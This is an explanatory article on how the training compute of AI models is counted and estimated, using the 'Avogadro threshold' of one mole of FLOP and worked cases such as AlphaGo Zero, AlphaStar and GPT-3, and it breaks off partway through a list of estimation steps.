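# AI training runs of one Avogadro's number of operations: measuring, tracking and forecasting training compute since 2010

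## What the Avogadro threshold is

The Avogadro threshold is a training compute of 6.022 × 10^23 operations, where training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. It is named after Avogadro's number, which chemists use to count atoms and molecules. In 2018, the largest publicly known training run had used perhaps a quarter of that amount, and the record was growing so quickly that a simple extrapolation predicted a run would cross the threshold within months. By the end of 2019, nobody had found a run that had crossed it. Today, the largest run with a public estimate is hundreds of times larger than the threshold.

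### Training as arithmetic

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a set of instructions for combining them with an input. To classify a photograph, the computer turns the picture into numbers, multiplies these by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with other weights. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "lorry". Engineers call this process a forward pass. In a new network the weights are random, so the scores are useless.

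Training is the search for better weights. The computer runs an example forward through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired answer, and then works back through the layers (the backward pass) to find which way each weight should move to shrink the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process with the next examples, many millions of times. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a well-known contest in 2012 and turned the field towards this method, went through 1.2 million images ninety times. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, had no human games to learn from, so it learned by playing against itself.

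Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and in a network of this kind the amount is the same whatever the example shows, which makes the operations in training countable. In many kinds of layer, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, so the pass takes about twice as many operations as there are parameters. This rule of thumb appears in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the largest public database of training runs. Multiplying the work per example by the number of examples gives the total. Someone who knows only which chips ran and for how long can also estimate it.

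OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (2018), which charted the largest training runs since 2012, argues that this total matters. It attributes progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute. It says the first two are hard to track, but compute can be measured given enough technical detail. OpenAI argued for counting the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because it thought this number was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. It cautioned that sometimes a huge amount of compute only exposes the shortcomings of the algorithm.

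### Counts, speeds and the petaflop/s-day

One addition or multiplication is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation (floating point is the format computers usually use to store numbers with a fractional part). "FLOPs" with a small s usually means a count of operations, while "FLOPS" with a capital S means operations per second. Confusing the two produces errors of an order of magnitude, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting. OpenAI's worked calculation for AlexNet uses "PF" for the speed of a graphics card in one line and for a total count of operations in the next. It is safer to write FLOP for the count and FLOP/s for the speed.

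Total operations relate to operations per second as distance does to speed. OpenAI put the peak speed of the graphics card behind AlexNet at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. One such card, running constantly at that speed, would need about 12,000 years to reach the Avogadro threshold. A cluster that sustained 10^17 FLOP/s would reach it in 70 days. Because the threshold is a total, a supercomputer's peak speed is not enough to determine whether a training run has passed it without the length of the run and its utilization, the share of peak speed it achieved.

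OpenAI's chart used a unit that multiplies a speed by a time, much as a kilowatt-hour does for energy. A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second, and a petaflop/s-day is that speed kept up for a day. The conversion takes two steps:

- 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in one petaflop/s-day
- 6.022 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP ≈ 6,970 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI described a petaflop/s-day as "about 10^20" operations. Using that rounded figure puts the threshold at about 6,020 petaflop/s-days, which is 14% too low. The error is small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of a run's compute, but it can explain why two conversions of the same number disagree.

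Chip-hours are another way to state the size of a run. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of Nvidia's H100 chip to train its model Grok 4. Chip-hours are more useful to a buyer than petaflop/s-days, since data centres rent chips by the hour, but they are a poorer guide to the number of operations, because how many a chip performs in an hour depends on utilization.

What counts as one operation is a convention, and the choice can change which side of the threshold a model falls on. OpenAI counted additions and multiplications separately and ignored numerical precision, so a 16-bit multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one. Epoch AI follows the same rules in the database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, where a combined multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP. Some papers count a multiply-add as a single operation, and a reader who misses this will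 be wrong by a factor of two. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about half the Avogadro threshold. A reader who mistook that figure for a count of multiply-adds would double it and wrongly place GPT-3 just over the threshold.

The total normally covers the run that produced the finished model and any later fine-tuning, but not earlier trial runs or abandoned attempts. A laboratory may therefore have used much more compute on a project than the total includes.

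### A number from chemistry

Avogadro's number, about 6.022 × 10^23, is the number of particles in a mole, the unit chemists use to convert between counts of atoms or molecules and weights in grams. Twelve grams of carbon contain about that many atoms, and eighteen grams of water about that many molecules. The number was an appealing threshold for AI training because people with some school chemistry remember it and because, in 2018, it was slightly above the largest known training run. It has no technical meaning for AI. Nothing special happens inside a neural network at that number of operations, and no theory predicts a new ability there.

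Discussions of compute often use round thresholds like this one. The European Union's AI Act attaches legal consequences to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about 17 times Avogadro's number. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably reached that threshold.

Avogadro's number is also a convenient unit. A mole of FLOP is 6.022 × 10^23 operations, so a run crosses the threshold when it exceeds one mole. The name began as something of a joke, but the unit replaces awkward exponents with figures that people can picture. If each operation were a molecule of water, AlphaGo Zero's training would fill a teaspoon and Grok 4's would fill a large bucket.

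| Model | Year | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days | Moles of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 0.0058 | 0.0000008 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1,740 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3,600 | 0.5 |
| *Avogadro threshold* | | 6.022 × 10^23 | 6,970 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 243,000 | 35 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5,800,000 | 830 |

The first two rows follow OpenAI's count, which put AlexNet at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times as much, or about 1,740 petaflop/s-days. Other estimates for AlphaGo Zero are higher, but there was little doubt that it ranked first. *Interpreting AI compute trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, called it the largest experiment of its day. Even runs above 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of a mole, stayed rare for some time. Epoch AI counts 11 such models in 2020 and 81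 by 2024.

Training compute rises by a factor of a billion from the top of the table to the bottom, a span of thirteen years. The last row, Grok 4, needs the most caution. Epoch AI still named it as the largest known run in September 2026, more than a year after xAI released it, but there may be larger runs that are not publicly known, since the leading developers now publish very little about how they train. Epoch AI gives no figure for several models that it believes to be very large, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Grok 4 estimate starts from what xAI disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and adds assumptions about how far the company scaled up. Epoch AI says xAI's public statements about this are often vague.

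The database that Our World in Data republishes sorts its training compute estimates into three grades. With 90% confidence, the best are accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, the middle grade to within a factor of 10, and the speculative grade to within a factor of about 31. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were about 31 times too high, the true figure would be 27 moles, well above the threshold. For AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 or 3, and three times its estimate is three quarters of a mole, a little below the threshold.

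Training compute is also a poor measure of a model's importance. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design used in GPT-3 and most language models since, reported a model that took about a hundred-thousandth of a mole of operations to train (0.089 petaflop/s-days, by OpenAI's estimate).

### The forecasts and the puzzle

The threshold became part of the history of forecasting through Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and assign probabilities to future events. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. Each question has written criteria for what counts as a Yes. Once the outcome is clear, the site's administrators resolve the question, and forecasters get higher scores for having assigned a high probability to what happened. Users state their probabilities directly rather than buying and selling shares whose price stands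 for a probability, as they would in a prediction market.

The site combines these individual answers into a community forecast, which is their median, with more weight on recent answers. A community forecast of 40% means that, after the weighting, half of the answers were at or below 40% and half were at or above it, not that 40% of users voted Yes. The median often beats any single forecaster because individual errors tend to cancel. Metaculus adds that this requires the whole group not to lean the same way, which is a real worry when one prominent chart gives everyone the same starting point.

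The forecasting question *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* had a deadline of the end of 2018. Its 141 forecasters gave a community forecast of 40%, and it resolved No. Metaculus' 2019 version moved the deadline to the end of 2019. The community forecast was 70%, and the question again resolved No.

The forecasters thought a one-mole run in 2018 was less likely than the trend implied. OpenAI had found that the compute of the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used a quarter of a mole. At that rate, the largest runs would reach a whole mole after two doublings, or about seven months, around the middle of 2018. GPT-3, two years after that, used only about half a mole.

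Training runs did become hundreds of times larger, as a reader of the chart would have expected, but years later than projected. AlphaGo Zero may have been a bad starting point, because the next-largest system for which OpenAI printed a full calculation, a machine translation model, used 79 petaflop/s-days, less than a twentieth as much as AlphaGo Zero. The fitted growth rate may also have been too steep to last once the hardware for a single run cost millions of dollars. Or perhaps some laboratory came closer to the line than outsiders could tell from its publications.

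## Counting operations from the model and its data

An outsider who knows a network's design and how much data it trained on can calculate its training compute without knowing anything about the chips. OpenAI used this method for most of the systems on its chart, and Epoch AI also prefers it in *Estimation*, the guidance for its database. The alternative, multiplying chips by time, usually involves guessing the chips' utilization.

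The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the number of multiply-adds in one forward pass.
2. Multiply by 2, because a multiply-add is two operations.
3. Multiply by 3, to cover the backward pass as well as the forward pass.
4. Multiply by the number of examples the network saw in training, counting an example again each time it came round.

The 3 in the third step comes from adding one forward pass to a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how the error changes with each of a layer's weights and with each of its inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the preceding layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as running the layer forwards. The first layer has no layer before it and needs only the calculation for its weights, so its backward pass takes about as many operations as its forward pass. Updating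 the weights also takes operations, but engineers usually run a large batch of examples before each update, so the number per example is tiny. With small batches, Epoch AI puts the backward pass at three times the forward pass for most layers, which would raise the total by a third.

OpenAI illustrated the method with ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015. One forward pass takes 11.4 billion multiply-adds, and the network went through 1.2 million images 128 times:

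- 11.4 × 10^9 multiply-adds × 2 × 3 = 6.84 × 10^10 FLOP per image
- 1.2 × 10^6 images × 128 = 1.54 × 10^8 images seen
- 6.84 × 10^10 × 1.54 × 10^8 ≈ 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP
- 1.05 × 10^19 ÷ 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 0.12 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI rounded along the way and printed 0.117. About 57,000 such runs would make a mole.

An "example" here means whatever the network processes in one forward pass. For ResNet, it is a picture. For Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, OpenAI counted each fiftieth of a second of audio as one example, so 12,000 hours of recordings came to about two billion.

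### When the paper gives no count

Many papers describe a network's layers but not its operations, so the estimator has to add them up. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, is small enough to count by hand. Its first layer is convolutional, so it slides small filters across the screen and repeats the same calculation at each position. There are 16 filters, each with 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 weights, and the layer applies each one at 20 × 20 positions. The layer has 3,072 weights but performs 1.23 million multiply-adds, because it uses each weight 400 times. The next two layers bring the total to 2.55 million. OpenAI multiplied this by 5 million updates of 32 examples each, and by the usual factors of 2 and 3, to get a little over 2 × 10^15 FLOP.

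Epoch AI recommends counting a layer's operations by doubling its number of connections, which gives the right answer whether or not the layer reuses its weights. Doubling the number of parameters would have given a badly wrong count for that first layer.

Mistakes in counting operations can be large. A worked example in Epoch AI's guide estimates that the convolutional layer of an imaginary network that reads sequences of images needs about 10^12 FLOP per image, but the guide's own table of layer formulas gives 1.6 × 10^8. The example uses the dimensions of the image instead of those of the filter, which makes the estimate for the whole training run about 700 times too high. The layer table in Epoch AI's current guidance contains the same faulty formula.

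A second estimate from chips and training time would catch an error of that size. OpenAI made both estimates whenever it could. For AlexNet, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and chip time gave 0.0058. Epoch AI compared the two methods on a few models and found that they differed by at most a factor of 1.7. It also tried profilers, software tools meant to count operations as they happen. Several worked for the forward pass, but none could reliably measure training.

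### The 6ND rule

For language models there is a shortcut that needs only two numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The rule of two operations per parameter holds well for transformers, so if the model has N parameters, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token and the backward pass about 4N. Over D training tokens the total, C, is:

C = 6ND

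D is the number of tokens processed, so a text that the model reads twice counts twice.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens:

- 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP
- 3.15 × 10^23 ÷ 6.022 × 10^23 ≈ 0.52 mole

Training GPT-3 took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days of compute. The model would have needed about 570 billion training tokens to reach the threshold. OpenAI published both the parameter count and the token count, so there is little doubt that GPT-3 falls below the threshold.

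Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, can be used to check the rule near the threshold. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.4 moles. Epoch AI's entry for the model also includes an estimate of 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.3 moles, based on chip-hours.

The rule leaves out some of the work, starting with part of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others in the text. Attention compares tokens directly with one another, and these comparisons involve no parameters. Their number per token grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's layer formulas make it possible to estimate the gap. Suppose that the model represents each token as a list of d numbers. A standard layer then has about 12d² weights, which cost 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. Comparing a token with a context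 of L tokens costs about 4Ld more. The omitted share is therefore:

4Ld ÷ 24d² = L ÷ 6d

The 2017 transformer represented each token with 1,024 numbers. At that width, a context of 20 tokens adds 0.3% to the operation count, and a context of about 6,000 tokens doubles it. Larger models are usually wider, so leaving out the operations that depend on context length matters only for longer texts.

Embeddings cause an error in the other direction. An embedding table stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the entry it needs. A table of 30,000 tokens with 1,024 numbers each has 31 million parameters, but looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Including these parameters in N inflates the operation count for a small model but hardly matters for one the size of GPT-3.

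The rule is generally less accurate for small models. The 2017 transformer had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18, and OpenAI's estimate of 0.089 petaflop/s-days equals 7.7 × 10^18.

Chips also do some work twice. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, but storing them all can take more memory than the chips have, so engineers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. If they recompute everything, each token requires an extra forward pass, and the chips perform 8ND operations instead of 6ND. By convention, the repeated operations don't count as training compute. Epoch AI's database has separate fields for the utilization that contributes to the model and for everything the hardware does. A forecast that GPT-3 would reach one mole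 would be wrong by either count, since even 8ND comes to only 0.70 mole.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel groups of parameters, called experts, and a small network sends each token to only a few of them. For such a model, N has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token, as Epoch AI specifies. Training a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 300 billion tokens takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.15 mole. Using the total parameter count instead would give 3 moles and wrongly put the model over the threshold.

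### The hard case: AlphaGo Zero

All of these calculations leave out the arithmetic needed to produce the training examples. AlphaGo Zero generated its own examples by playing against itself, which took far more arithmetic than learning from the games did. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, nearly all of which ended with a forward pass to judge the position reached. Positions from a game entered the ordinary training process, with its forward and backward passes, only after the game was over.

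DeepMind trained two versions, one for three days and a larger one for 40 days. The three-day version played 4.9 million games and the 40-day version played 29 million. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an analysis of the resources behind the project, takes a game to last 211 moves. With those figures and the design of the larger network, the operations can be counted:

- One forward pass: 40 blocks, each with two convolutional layers of 256 filters on a 19 × 19 board, take about 1.7 × 10^10 multiply-adds, or 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP.
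- Self-play: 29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 passes × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Learning: 3.1 million batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

Self-play took 0.55 mole of operations, and learning took about 0.001 mole. Applying the standard method only to the positions the network learned from would miss more than 99% of the operations.

The hardware also suggests that generating the games took more computation than learning from them. *Zero performance*, a discussion on a computer-Go mailing list, compares the 64 graphics cards used for learning with an estimated 1,500 or more TPUs, Google's AI chips, used to generate the games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* puts the number of TPUs at 6,380. Because these estimates differ so much, the number of games, which DeepMind reported, is a better basis for counting operations than chip time.

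OpenAI's chart places AlphaGo Zero at about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, or 0.26 mole. (The headline figure of 300,000 times AlexNet gives 1,740.) *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) drew on a dataset, later part of Epoch AI's, that lists about twice as much, roughly 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP or 0.57 mole. This is close to the count above, so it seems to cover the full 40 days of self-play.

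The scope of the smaller figure is less clear because OpenAI published no calculation for AlphaGo Zero. The figure must include self-play, since learning alone accounts for far less. Someone may have counted each multiply-add as one operation, which would reduce 3.3 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^23, or about 1,900 petaflop/s-days. That would contradict OpenAI's stated method, and the match with the smaller figure may be a coincidence. A chip-time estimate that assumed too few chips could produce the same gap.

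The choice of figure changes which runs count as records. By OpenAI's figure, GPT-3 used twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which Alex Lyzhov found a ratio of 1.5. By the later dataset's figure, GPT-3 used slightly less compute than AlphaGo Zero, so it wasn't a record run.

People in online discussions have also claimed, without giving a calculation, that AlphaGo Zero took "about a mole" of operations. If that were exact, the run would have reached the threshold in 2017, before anybody asked the forecasting question. The claim is best read as rounding to the nearest power of ten, but it might also reflect the wider project. The later dataset gives AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of the program, about half as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, for a combined total of more than 0.8 mole.

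The single run is unlikely to have reached a mole in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, which doesn't rule it out, because twice 0.57 is 1.1 moles. The game count is stronger evidence against it. With 29 million games and 1,600 passes per move, the games would have had to average about 380 moves to reach a mole, compared with the 211 in the estimate.

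### What belongs in the total

Two people can agree on every fact about a training run and still report different totals. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case, because counting self-play makes its total about 500 times as large. I think most people would count it, since the network could not have learned without the games, and both published estimates include it.

Reinforcement learning now raises the same issue for language models. The model writes many answers and learns from how they score. Writing each token takes about 2N operations, before the model learns anything from the answer, and a 6ND count based only on the original training text leaves these operations out.

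Training compute figures usually exclude trial runs, partly because papers often don't report them, as Sevilla and colleagues point out. Epoch AI adds that someone reproducing the result needs only the final version. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, but it decided that a second run would cost too much. If it had retrained the model, the two runs would have used 1.05 moles of operations in total, but the official training compute would still have been 0.52 moles, because only the final run counts.

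Counts for architecture search don't fully follow that rule. In an architecture search, a program tries out many network designs and keeps the best. OpenAI counted all 12,800 networks in one such search and got 22 petaflop/s-days, an average of less than 0.002 per network. If researchers had tried the same designs by hand, the usual convention would have counted only the last one.

Epoch AI's database has two slightly different rules for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Its field descriptions define training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. Under its estimation guidance, training compute includes pretraining and any pretrained components, but fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Only 260 of the 3,731 models have an entry in that column. The two rules give similar totals when fine-tuning is brief. Including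 pretrained components has a bigger effect. If a team spends an afternoon adapting another team's one-mole model, the result counts as just over one mole.

Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI weights operations by their number of bits. Doing so would halve the count for a 16-bit run relative to a 32-bit run with the same number of operations. For older models that used integer arithmetic, Epoch AI counts the integer operations.

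None of these rules can be applied if the developer withholds the inputs. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database, 2,377 have a parameter count and only 1,429 have a figure for training compute.

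## Estimating compute from chips and training time

When a developer withholds the size of a network or the amount of training data, outsiders may still know which chips did the work and how long they ran. The estimate is then a single multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilization

The peak speed on a chip's datasheet assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy at every moment, which doesn't happen in a real run. Chips wait for data from memory and, when many of them share a job, for one another's results. OpenAI assumed that graphics cards reached 33% of their peak speed and ordinary processors 17%. It based these figures on its own experience and replaced them when it had better information, for example from the researchers who had trained the system.

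### Checking chip time against operation counts

AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Taking 5.5 days:

- 2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 3.16 × 10^12 FLOP/s
- 3.16 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP at peak speed
- 1.5 × 10^18 × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The operation count uses none of these inputs. It multiplies 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image by 2, 3, 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them. OpenAI's result was 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, 7% below the estimate from chip time.

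OpenAI published both calculations for four other systems. Dividing the operation count by what the chips could have done at peak speed gives the utilization that would make the two methods agree exactly:

| System | Operation count (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 31% |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 30% |
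| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 23% |

The VGG estimates are closer than they look, because OpenAI rounded up when calculating the estimate from chip time. Its inputs multiply to 0.10. For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed 50% utilization. The usual 33% would have given about two-thirds of the operation count.

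OpenAI warned that a chip-time estimate can easily be off by a factor of 2, and occasionally by more. These implied utilizations are consistent with that warning, and other measurements vary about as much. Epoch AI measured utilizations of 30% to 75% for image networks on single graphics cards, and it cites about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a later Google language model. Assuming 33% utilization for GPT-3 would have made a chip-time estimate about a third too high, at 0.7 mole, which is still below the threshold.

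### AlphaStar, above and below the line

AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, a real-time strategy video game. Estimates of its training compute range from a tenth of a mole to four moles, although they are all based on the same few published numbers.

DeepMind trained two main versions. The first beat two professional players in matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019. It came out of a "league", a population of agents that learned by playing against one another. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the blog post that introduced the program, the league ran for 14 days, "using 16 TPUs for each agent", and a chart in the post numbered the agents up to 600. A commenter on an internet forum multiplied these figures, taking 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s as the speed of a TPU:

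- 600 agents × 16 TPUs × 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s by the end of the run
- half of that on average, because the league grew as it went along: 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 2,000 petaflop/s
- 2,000 petaflop/s × 14 days = 28,000 petaflop/s-days, or 4.0 moles

This calculation omits utilization, but 33% utilization would only lower the estimate to 1.3 moles. The bigger mistake is in the number of agents. According to DeepMind's post, the company froze the original agents whenever new competitors branched off from them. A frozen agent still serves as an opponent, but it no longer learns, so it doesn't need its own training chips.

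DeepMind did not say how many agents were learning at once in January, so there is no firm estimate of that run's compute. At 33% utilization, about 225 agents would have had to learn simultaneously for all 14 days to reach a mole of operations. If there were 12, as in the later version, the total was about 370 petaflop/s-days, or 0.05 mole.

The later version is better documented. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.), published in October 2019, two months before the deadline of the second Metaculus question, described a new league with 12 learning agents. Three were main players, one for each of the game's races, and the other nine searched for weaknesses in them or in the league as a whole. Each agent trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days. The league produced almost 900 distinct players, nearly all of them frozen copies, which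 suggests that most of the 600 in January were frozen too. DeepMind (2019) added that the new league did not start from agents trained in earlier experiments, so there is no reason to add January's compute to the total.

Alex Lyzhov used these figures in his 2021 analysis, with the same TPU speed as the forum estimate:

- 12 agents × 32 TPUs = 384 TPUs
- 384 × 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.61 × 10^17 FLOP/s
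- 1.61 × 10^17 FLOP/s × 44 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP at peak speed
- 6.1 × 10^23 × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.34 mole

The third line is 1.02 moles. Anyone who left out utilization would therefore have concluded that AlphaStar had just crossed the threshold.

A reader then objected that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards and that the right answer was 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A board carries four chips, as TOP500's *Google Offers Glimpse of Third Generation TPU Processor* notes, and 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s is the speed of a board. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, lists that speed alongside 128 GB of memory, while Google Cloud's *TPU v3* gives a single chip 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s and about a quarter of the memory. If DeepMind's "32 TPUs" were chips, the estimate becomes:

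384 × 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.10 mole

The objection is right about the hardware but probably wrong about AlphaStar. According to the methods section of Vinyals and colleagues' paper, each agent used 16 TPU devices with eight cores each to choose moves in the games, and another 128 cores for learning. That makes 256 cores per agent. With two cores per chip and four chips per board, 256 cores are 128 chips, or 32 boards. The "32 TPUs" must therefore be boards, as Lyzhov assumed.

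Other sources counted the hardware correctly but misnamed it. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) reported 384 units of eight cores each, 3,072 cores in all, but called them chips. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a research paper on reusing earlier training, also refers to 32 chips per agent but prices each as an eight-core unit.

If anything, Lyzhov's figure for peak speed is slightly low. Google Cloud's current per-chip figure gives 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s for a four-chip board, which raises the estimate to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.39 mole.

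| Estimate | Main assumption | FLOP | Moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, January version | 300 agents learning on average, at peak speed | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.0 |
| Lyzhov's inputs at peak speed | 12 agents, 32 boards each | 6.1 × 10^23 | 1.02 |
| Lyzhov's inputs with the newer chip speed | 12 agents, 32 boards each, 33% utilization | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.39 |
| Lyzhov | 12 agents, 32 boards each, 33% utilization | 2.0 × 10^23 | 0.34 |
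| The objection | 12 agents, 32 chips each, 33% utilization | 5.9 × 10^22 | 0.10 |

The weakest input is now the 33% utilization, which OpenAI proposed for graphics cards, not TPUs. Even at the higher peak speed, the TPUs would have needed at least 84% utilization to reach one mole of operations in October. Epoch AI considers more than 75% very unlikely on a single graphics card, and large groups of chips usually achieve lower utilization.

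The true utilization may well have been lower than 33%. AlphaStar's network had 139 million weights, and each agent's learning cores processed about 50,000 steps of play per second. (*TStarBot-X* (2020), a paper on another StarCraft program, gives the speed as 390 per TPU core, which comes to the same number over 128 cores.) If each weight took part in one multiply-add per forward pass, the learning would have needed:

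6 × 1.39 × 10^8 weights × 50,000 steps per second × 3.8 × 10^6 seconds × 12 agents ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 0.003 mole, which is a minimum because the network reuses some of its weights for every unit on the map, as DQN's filters repeat the same calculation across the screen. Half of the TPU cores did the learning, so learning should account for half of Lyzhov's total. That would require the network to use the average weight about 50 times per step. This is possible, since a player can command hundreds of units, but far from certain. I would treat 0.4 mole as a likely upper end for AlphaStar, not a central estimate.

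### A checklist for chip-time estimates

The AlphaStar estimates went wrong in ways that are common in this kind of work. Before relying on a chip-time estimate, it is worth checking several things:

- Whether "TPU" or "GPU" means a core, a chip or a board. Lyzhov got AlphaStar right, but for Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 2,048 TPU cores, he counted four cores to a board instead of eight and doubled the estimate. Epoch AI's guidance turns "128 TPUv3 instances for two days" into 256 chip-days, which would be four times too low if an instance is a board.
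- Which number format the peak speed refers to. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and a datasheet lists a speed for each format. For hardware in papers from 2018, Epoch AI found an average peak of 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers, a difference of nearly a factor of 12. It suggests assuming 32-bit for work before 2019 and the faster format for large models that companies trained later.
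- Whether the speed is a peak or an achieved speed. Leaving out utilization typically makes an estimate two or three times too high, and applying it to a speed that already includes it makes the estimate too low by the same factor.
- How many of the chips were training at the same time. The forum estimate for AlphaStar assumed an average of 300 learning agents, 25 times as many as DeepMind used in October.
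- Whether the published hardware belongs to the run in question. DeepMind's January and October figures describe different leagues, so combining the 600 agents of one with the 44 days of the other would produce a total for a run that never took place.

OpenAI's estimate for a machine translation system shows how much the last point can matter. The reported training run used 96 graphics cards for nine days, or about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. The production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it should have taken 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days for the production model. Even if every hardware figure is exact, the plausible range is 24 to 240 petaflop/s-days.

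When a paper doesn't name its chips, Epoch AI suggests using the average peak speed of the hardware in that year's papers. Its 16-bit averages for 2019 and 2020 are both exactly 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the speed of a four-chip TPU board. Applying that figure to individual chips could produce a compute estimate several times too high.

### When the developer discloses almost nothing

For most leading models since 2023, outsiders have also had to guess the number of chips or the length of the run. Epoch AI's confidence grades, whose definitions Our World in Data reproduces, depend mainly on where these inputs come from. If a laboratory states in a technical paper that it trained a model on 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days, Epoch AI grades the estimate "confident", with an error factor of 3. If the number of chips comes from a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast, the grade is "likely",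 with a factor of 10. An estimate based on the compute of other models with similar abilities is "speculative", with a factor of 31.

An unknown utilization does not lower the grade by itself, because Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical of large training runs, and that range fits within a factor of 3. An unknown number format can lower it, however. For example, MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model for a week on one V100 chip but did not report the format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. The grade also reflects whichever of compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain, so a model with well-documented compute can have a poor grade if its dataset size is unknown.

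Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. OpenAI released no training details, so the figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP comes from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. If the true figure were 31 times smaller, the run would still have used 1.1 times Avogadro's number of operations.

Some estimates start from money. For Mistral Large, a French language model, Epoch AI divided the known cost of training by a cloud company's rental price for chips. Where even a cost is missing, it works backwards from the model's test results:

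1. Collect the scores on many standard tests, called benchmarks, of models whose training compute is known.
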